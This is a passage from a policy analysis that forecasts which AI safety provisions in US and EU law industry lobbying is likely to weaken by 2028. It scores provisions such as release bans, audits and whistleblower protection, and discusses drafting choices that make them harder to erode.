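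Neither study can show that the industry caused any particular law to change. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy against the public interest that results from industry influence. Experts can describe lobbying, and articles can report it, even when no one knows what the legislature would have done without it. To find out, a researcher would need to compare provisions that companies fought with similar ones they did not, and follow both to the final text. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or determine what causes it.

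### The danger of famous cases

The two sets of articles in the study by Birhane and colleagues show how much the choice of cases can matter. The team collected the first 25 articles from news its members had shared with one another, and drew the other 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second. Someone who read only the first set would have thought reports of lobbying were about 13 times as common as the Reuters sample suggests.

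Historians of copyright and patents face the same problem. If 100 industries ask for a favourable law and 40 succeed, but historians write about 20 of the successes and only five of the failures, their readers will see industry win 80% of the time. Historians cover Disney's lobbying over Mickey Mouse's copyright and the SOPA blackout because they make good stories. Baumgartner and colleagues chose the issues they studied at random to avoid this bias.

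The famous cases can also understate how often business succeeds, because a company that quietly gets one definition changed in committee may never attract a historian. Culpepper's theory suggests that business does best in such quiet cases. The famous cases are therefore useful for identifying methods to watch for, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often business will succeed.

### A back-test from 2024

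One way to check the comparison is to apply it to June 2024, when SB 1047 was before California's legislature, Colorado had just passed its AI law, and the EU's AI Act was about to become law. The table gives the predictions that someone who knew only the history of copyright and patents might reasonably have made at that time.

| Subject | Prediction in 2024 | Reason from copyright or patents | Result by December 2026 | Mark |
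|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Legislators will drop them from strict bills | Negotiators trade away protections for people who aren't in the room | Dropped in California and New York | Hit |
| Audits | No state will then bring them back | Trade deals ratcheted patent rules in one direction | Illinois required annual audits | Miss |
| Fines | Maximum fines will fall | Copyright penalties moved the way organised lawyers wanted | Fell by 90% in both states | Hit |
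| Start dates | Most will slip | Drug companies profited from every month of delay | Slipped in Colorado, New York and for the EU's high-risk rules, but not in California or for the EU's general-purpose rules | Hit |
| Preemption | Companies will try to move the decision to Washington | Drug and software companies moved patents into trade talks | Repeated attempts from 2025 | Hit |
| Preemption | They will succeed | TRIPS passed, and so did the ban on breaking digital locks | No federal law displaced the state frontier laws | Miss |
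| Election spending | The industry will far outspend its opponents | The public side had little money in 1998 | The two sides spent similar amounts on candidates | Miss |

Four correct predictions out of seven is a modest score. If each prediction had an even chance of being right, random guessing would get at least four right half the time. The test is also generous, because anyone who writes predictions after the event can choose ones that look good. The simple rule that companies resist whatever costs them money would have produced the same four correct predictions without any history.

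Predictions based on intellectual property history were good for changes to the wording and timing of laws, but poor for contests with well-organised opponents. The 2025 moratorium failed against a broad alliance, and Anthropic's money helped to match spending by the industry's super PACs. Illinois fits this explanation less well. Its audit requirement may have been easier to enact because the audits check a company only against its own standards.

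Most of the experts interviewed in early 2024 rightly worried about weak regulation. But none said that companies were trying to change who would govern AI, although Wei and colleagues' examples of this kind of capture included weak federal laws that override state ones. By the following year, such a law was the industry's main demand. The interviewers had asked about current practice, so the experts did not exactly get a forecast wrong. Still, someone who knew how patents became a trade issue would have had reason to look for an attempt to change who governs AI.

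Copyright history was a poor guide even to the methods the AI industry would use in elections. Copyright owners had relied mainly on lobbyists, testimony and drafting sessions, and little in their record suggested that AI companies would turn to super PACs. The cryptocurrency industry was the better precedent. Callander notes that it used the huge market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

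## Which AI safety provisions are likely to be weakened

Copyright and patent history best predicted changes to a law's wording and dates, so this forecast assesses each provision separately. It runs to December 31, 2028. Its scores and probabilities are judgements, and others could reach different numbers from the same evidence.

### A scoring rule

The rule has five questions. The first is how much the provision costs the few firms that pay for it, from 1 (little) to 3 (a great deal). Each of the other four adds up to 2 points:

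- Would few voters notice if the provision changed?
- Does it lack an organised group that would defend it?
- Could a new definition or start date remove most of its effect?
- Does no other industry gain from it?

A provision's score is its cost multiplied by the sum of the other four answers, so the maximum is 24. Cost is a multiplier because a firm has little reason to fight a duty that costs it almost nothing, even if it could easily win.

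| Provision | Cost | Few would notice | Weak defence | Easy to hollow out | No industry gains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release bans | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Liability and private lawsuits | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Deployer duties | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Coverage thresholds | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Mandatory audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Early-warning incident reports | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
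| Fines | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Whistleblower protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Published safety frameworks | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Child-safety rules for chatbots | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The ranking depends heavily on multiplying cost by the other answers. If cost were added instead, nine of the ten provisions would score between 6 and 8, and only child safety would fall outside that range. The rule is therefore more useful for explaining a forecast than for making one.

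Legal status matters at least as much as the score, because legislators can omit a provision that is not yet law by doing nothing, while somebody has to act to change one that is. In the study of 98 federal lobbying issues, policy changed on about 40% within four years, or roughly 22% over two years, counting changes in either direction. AI laws have been less stable. Of the five discussed so far (California's, New York's, Illinois's, Colorado's and the EU's), three became less demanding within about two years of passing. Based on these two rough rates, 30% seems a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a single enacted provision of average exposure will be weakened within two years.

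### The forecast

Each probability is the chance that the statement in the second column will be true at the end of 2028. A federal law that overrides a state duty counts as weakening it only if the federal law imposes a looser duty, one that takes effect later, or none at all.

| Provision | What would count | Chance | Likeliest form | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release bans | No US law forbids releasing a dangerous model or requires approval first | 85% | Omitted, with a power to suspend models instead | Costs developers the most |
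| Liability and private lawsuits | No frontier law gives injured people a new right to sue | 80% | Omitted | Damages have no ceiling, and future victims cannot organise |
| Deployer duties | Colorado's new law demands less than its 2026 text and draft rules | 65% | A narrower test of when software influences a decision | A lawsuit and unfinished rules |
| Early-warning incident reports | Neither California, New York nor Congress requires reports of stolen model weights before someone is hurt | 55% | The trigger stays tied to injury | Few voters know of the gap |
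| Coverage thresholds | A state or federal change releases firms that the state laws now cover | 45% | A higher computing threshold | One number changes every duty |
| Mandatory audits | Illinois's annual audit starts late, narrows or gives way to a weaker federal one | 40% | A later start | Few voters would notice, but auditors would object |
| Fines | A state maximum falls, or firms gain time to correct violations without penalty | 25% | A correction period | Fines are already small |
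| Whistleblower protection | California or Illinois protects fewer people or disclosures | 20% | Fewer staff covered | Employees are sympathetic and the cost is low |
| Published safety frameworks | Large developers no longer have to publish and follow one in some state that now requires it | 15% | Wider permission to redact | The largest developers already publish them |
| Child-safety rules for chatbots | Congress overrides state rules protecting minors | 10% | An exemption with a vague condition attached | Parents are organised and voters care |

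The figure for early warnings combines three ways the duty could return. Congress might adopt it (25%), New York might restore it by statute or regulation (15%), and California might amend SB 53 (10%). If these chances were independent, the probability that none of the three happened would be 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 57%. The figure isn't higher, even though both states have already dropped the duty, because security officials have reasons to want the reports.

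### Release bans, liability and deployer duties

A release ban would have to overcome the objections that stopped it in California and New York. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a bill that comes close to one. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before releasing them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Voters can easily understand such a test, which helps its supporters, but developers would lose sales during any delay.

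Congress is more likely to adopt emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act than a ban like SB 1047's. Under that ban, a developer had to satisfy itself before release that a model carried no unreasonable risk, and answer for that judgement later. The emergency powers instead require the Commerce Secretary to show that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets severe penalties for violating an order, at up to $10 million a day, with up to ten years in prison for wilful violations. Developers could still accept these powers more easily than a ban, because the powers would rarely affect them.

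Liability has the opposite problem from a release ban, because the harm is easy to understand but the legal details are not. Only the attorney general can enforce Illinois's frontier law (Latham & Watkins, 2026). People injured by a model can still sue under ordinary negligence law, so omitting a new right to sue would leave them no worse off than today. But they would have to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer holds most of the evidence. The chance of a new right is 20% mainly because parents and state attorneys general already know how to bring cases against AI companies and might support a broader bill.

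Colorado's deployer duties could weaken in three ways. The attorney general might adopt a narrower final rule than the October draft (35%), a court might block part of the law (30%), or legislators might amend it for a third time (25%). If these events were independent, the chance of at least one would be 66% (1 − 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.75). The privacy group EPIC will probably oppose all three. According to Broadband Breakfast, it has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. But it has far fewer allies in Colorado's rulemaking than the banks and technology companies do.

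A narrower rule in Colorado could still be an improvement. If the final rule dropped some trivial uses of software but still covered software that decides who gets a job, it would count as weakened here, even though the public might lose nothing.

### Child safety, published frameworks and whistleblowers

Child-safety rules have the best defenders of any provision in the table, and politicians of both parties compete to propose them. One bill in Congress would ban AI companions for minors. According to Reason, it would also require chatbot companies to freeze every user's account until the user proved their age, for example with government ID or biometric data. This requirement would bring customers to companies that sell age checks.

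The serious objection to that bill concerns privacy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the bill could link every chatbot conversation to a verified identity, and Reason pointed out that one verification company had left personal data exposed for more than a year. Courts may block some of these rules on privacy grounds. The forecast leaves out rulings against a single state because many states are passing different rules, and at least one will probably lose in court.

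The duty to publish frameworks is less likely to be weakened, because repealing it in one state would help developers little. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer that wanted to stop publishing its framework would therefore need relief from all three states or from Congress. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a national standard in practice.

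But a company can weaken its own framework without any change in the law. If a framework requires four tests before each release and the company rewrites it to require two, the legal duty to follow the framework remains the same. The 15% figure excludes such changes, which are probably the more common danger. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to publish a justification within 30 days of a major change, which would at least let critics examine their reasons.

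Whistleblower protection has a mixed record. New York dropped it and California narrowed it, but Illinois included it along with confidential reporting channels, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a section against retaliation, but the FRONTIER Act has none. An employee could use the confidential channel that the act would give the public for reporting incidents, but the act would not stop her employer from firing her for doing so.

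The omission may help employees in states that already protect them. The FRONTIER Act blocks state rules on some subjects, but whistleblower protection isn't one of them, so California's and Illinois's protections would probably survive.

### The audit duty in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly compliance audit of any developer that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The very largest developers also need licensed verifiers, which must report at least every six months.

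Suppose the next Congress passed the bill unchanged, it became law on July 1, 2027, and the Commerce Department licensed the first verifier the following March. The dates would then run as follows:

1. July 1, 2027: states can no longer impose new audit duties on developers.
2. December 28, 2027: the department's licensing rules are due.
3. January 1, 2028: Illinois's audits would have begun, but a court would probably find that the federal act had displaced them.
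4. July 1, 2028: developers must have published their frameworks and hired compliance auditors.
5. March 2029: the largest developers must have hired licensed verifiers.
6. About September 2029: the first verifier's report is due.

Even if every deadline were met, Illinois's audit duty would end six months before the federal one began, and no licensed verifier would have to report until well after 2028.

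The bill's weakest point is licensing. The largest developers must have a verifier starting one year after the department first licenses one with room for a client, but the bill sets no deadline for that first licence. If the department never issued one, the duty would never begin, much as the technical measures promised to copyright owners in 1998 never arrived. A company that disliked outside verification could delay it by persuading officials to be cautious about licensing.

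The compliance audit has a firmer start date, but the auditor checks less, reporting whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework. The first framework and the first auditor are due on the same day, so the auditor would at first have almost no record to examine. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. If the Commerce Department wanted strong audits, it could fill some of these gaps by setting stricter minimum requirements for frameworks, which would give the auditor more to check.

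The verifier's standard is more ambitious and harder to apply. Precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This could permit a lot of danger if it is read as an expected-value calculation. If a model's expected benefits were $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a 9% chance of catastrophe would pass, since the expected loss is only $90 billion. A verifier might well refuse to reason this way, and the department could forbid it. But the developer would supply most of the estimates of benefit and has a strong incentive to make them large.

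After a critical report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough, and the developer must send a summary to the department within 30 days of receiving the original report. The bill does not expressly require the developer to make the corrections. The department must specify in its rules when corrective action becomes mandatory, so the strength of the requirement depends largely on how officials write those rules. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophe, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

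Three other clauses would be easy to narrow further, or would weaken the audits as they stand:

- Access. A developer may forbid a compliance auditor to take notes or copy documents. Limits on verifiers must be "narrowly tailored", but the bill sets no such condition for compliance auditors.
- Money. The fees that developers pay cover only the cost of their registration. The department would need money from Congress every year to license and supervise verifiers.
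- State enforcement. State attorneys general may sue over violations, but a later federal lawsuit over the same violations suspends theirs. A federal attorney general who then settled cheaply could end the state's case.

The bill also has protections against weak audits. A developer cannot make an auditor's pay depend on the result. The department must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved prove inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Officials can order an extra assessment at any time.

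The audits have organised supporters too. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and accepts no corporate donations, is working with the sponsors on the text. Verifiers would have money at stake once the department began licensing them, but hardly any exist today. If Congress passes a version of the bill, there is about a 60% chance that its audit provisions will be weaker than those of July 2026. A later start or a higher threshold for verification is more likely than removal, because the sponsors need something to offer in exchange for preemption.

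### What forecasters and markets expected

Published forecasts mostly concern whether Congress will pass any AI law, and they gave low odds for 2026. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* showed a 21% chance in mid-2026, based on 820 forecasters. *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) reported that in May, bettors on Polymarket put the chance of a federal AI safety bill becoming law by the end of the year at 13%. A market on the betting exchange Kalshi traded mostly between 20% and 32%, according to Octagon AI.

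These numbers differ partly because the questions were different. Metaculus counted executive orders, but Kalshi, as Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* explains, required a law that restricted products using large language models, for example by limiting how companies train them or what they may be used for. A law that only required audits might not have counted. The Polymarket price is also weak evidence, because bettors had traded only about $99,000 in more than six months.

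The chance that a federal law will override state frontier laws by the end of 2028 is probably about 30%. Treating 13% and 32% as rough yearly rates gives a 24% to 54% chance of a federal law over two years, and the estimate is near the bottom of that range because some of the laws that would satisfy these markets would leave the states alone. In September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Smith, however, thought the midterms could bring a federal standard. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, advised anyone who wanted an AI law to prepare for the months after the midterms and pass it before the next primaries. If he is right, most of the 30% chance falls in 2027.

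None of these markets covered whether a particular provision would be weakened. A question on Mantic about federal preemption came closest, but it would resolve as yes even for a narrow clause, or for a law that also created strong federal duties. Its answer alone would therefore not show whether the public had lost protection.

### How three events would change the numbers

The next table shows how the forecast would change after each of three events in 2027. One is an accident that seriously injures or kills more than 50 people and that investigators trace to a frontier model. Another is a federal law resembling the FRONTIER Act. The third is a split among developers, in which at least one leading developer keeps campaigning for outside checks through 2028 while others oppose them.

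| Provision | Forecast | After an accident | After a federal law | With a lasting split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release bans | 85% | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| Liability and private lawsuits | 80% | 55% | 80% | 80% |
| Deployer duties | 65% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Early-warning incident reports | 55% | 20% | 20% | 45% |
| Coverage thresholds | 45% | 25% | 70% | 40% |
| Mandatory audits | 40% | 20% | 60% | 30% |
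| Fines | 25% | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Whistleblower protection | 20% | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Published safety frameworks | 15% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Child-safety rules for chatbots | 10% | 10% | 15% | 10% |

An accident would change the most estimates, but its effects would depend on what went wrong. If the accident involved a stolen model, legislators would probably restore early reporting within months. If it involved a model that the developer had released after passing every audit, people might lose faith in audits and ask for a release ban. Neither case would have much effect on Colorado's rules on hiring and lending.

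A federal law would restore the requirement to report stolen model weights and raise the maximum fines, but it would also exempt some companies that state laws now cover and could delay the first audits. A law that overrode state laws without creating any duties of its own would be far worse for the public, because it would remove every state provision on frontier AI within its scope. With Democrats controlling both chambers of Congress, the chance of such a law by the end of 2028 is perhaps 3%.

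The split has a smaller effect because it already exists and the forecast already includes about an even chance that it will last. The forecast would change more if the split ended than if it continued. If Anthropic accepted a federal deal without strong audits, the chance that audits would be weakened might rise from 40% to 55%, because supporters of audits would lose funding and their best evidence that a leading company can operate under the rule.

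### Signs to watch in a bill's text

Most of these signs fit in a line or two, and a bill's official summary may leave them out:

- A threshold that officials may raise but not lower, as in the FRONTIER Act, even though the bill tells them to consider advances in efficiency that could justify lowering it.
- A duty that begins when an agency acts, with no deadline for the agency.
- A list of punishable violations that omits one of the main duties.
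- An incident that counts only if it "results in" injury.
- Words such as "substantially" or "material" added to a duty that was previously absolute.
- A change from counting each day of a violation to counting the whole episode once.
- Preemption that takes effect on signature while the federal duties begin later.

An exemption for "generally applicable" state laws also needs checking. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* found very little agreement among experts about what that phrase means. The FRONTIER Act makes the meaning clearer by describing generally applicable laws as ones that do not target AI developers. Ordinary fraud law would clearly qualify, but a state law on dangerous software that in practice applied to three AI companies might not, and the companies could ask a court to decide.

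Some changes are harmless or useful. A later date may give auditors time to learn the work, and the word "material" may keep trivial events out of reports. One test of a change is whether its sponsor can name the problem it solves and whether a narrower change would have solved it. The injury requirement for stolen weights fails this test because a narrower change would have been enough.

### Drafting choices that resist erosion

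A legislature can protect a start date by including a fallback. The FRONTIER Act could require the largest developers to hire an auditor who meets the bill's general competence rules if no verifier has a licence by January 2029. Delays by the department or future verifiers would then not postpone the duty. The check would be less specialised for a while, but that is better than none as long as nobody treats it as proof that a model is safe.

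A law can define some of its numbers so that they adjust automatically. A fine set at 1% of annual revenue would be $500 million for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, and would rise as revenue grew. A law could also cover the ten developers that spend the most on training, instead of everyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Cheaper computing wouldn't make a top-ten rule obsolete, but the rule would still miss a small laboratory that found a much more efficient way to build a dangerous model.

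Preemption is easier to reverse if it depends on the federal duty that replaces state law. A clause could return power to the states if Congress repealed the duty, a court blocked it or the office responsible for it lost its funding. The Center for American Progress (2025) recommends as a model the Clean Air Act, which sets minimum federal standards. Developers would object that they could face new state rules at short notice. A six-month transition period would partly answer that objection.

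Legislators can also create defenders for a provision. Paid auditors will oppose repeal of an audit rule, and a state attorney general with an independent right to sue will oppose losing it. But such groups will defend a rule even after it has stopped being useful, as songwriters' societies did with copyright terms.

The best argument against making a law hard to change is that nobody yet knows which safety rules work. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving detailed technical standards out of the statute, because he thinks a framework has to stay flexible as models and best practices change. The 1976 cable television clause, which was useful only briefly, supports his view. Making amendment difficult would also hinder attempts to make a law stricter, such as a bill in the New York State Senate that would add outside verification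 to the state's frontier law.

The two aims conflict less if the statute separates what is likely to change from what isn't. Test methods, reporting forms and technical standards will need frequent revision, so an agency should set them. Start dates, funding, penalties and the public's right to see results depend much less on the state of the technology, so legislators can fix them in the statute. Thresholds fall between these two groups, and officials should be able to raise or lower them if they publish their reasons.

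Setting an expiry date for the duties would be a risky way to make Congress revise them. If Congress had a 70% chance of renewing a law every four years, the law would have a 34% chance of surviving three renewals, even if most members supported it each time. A compulsory review would produce much of the same information without the risk that the duties lapse because the Senate runs out of time.
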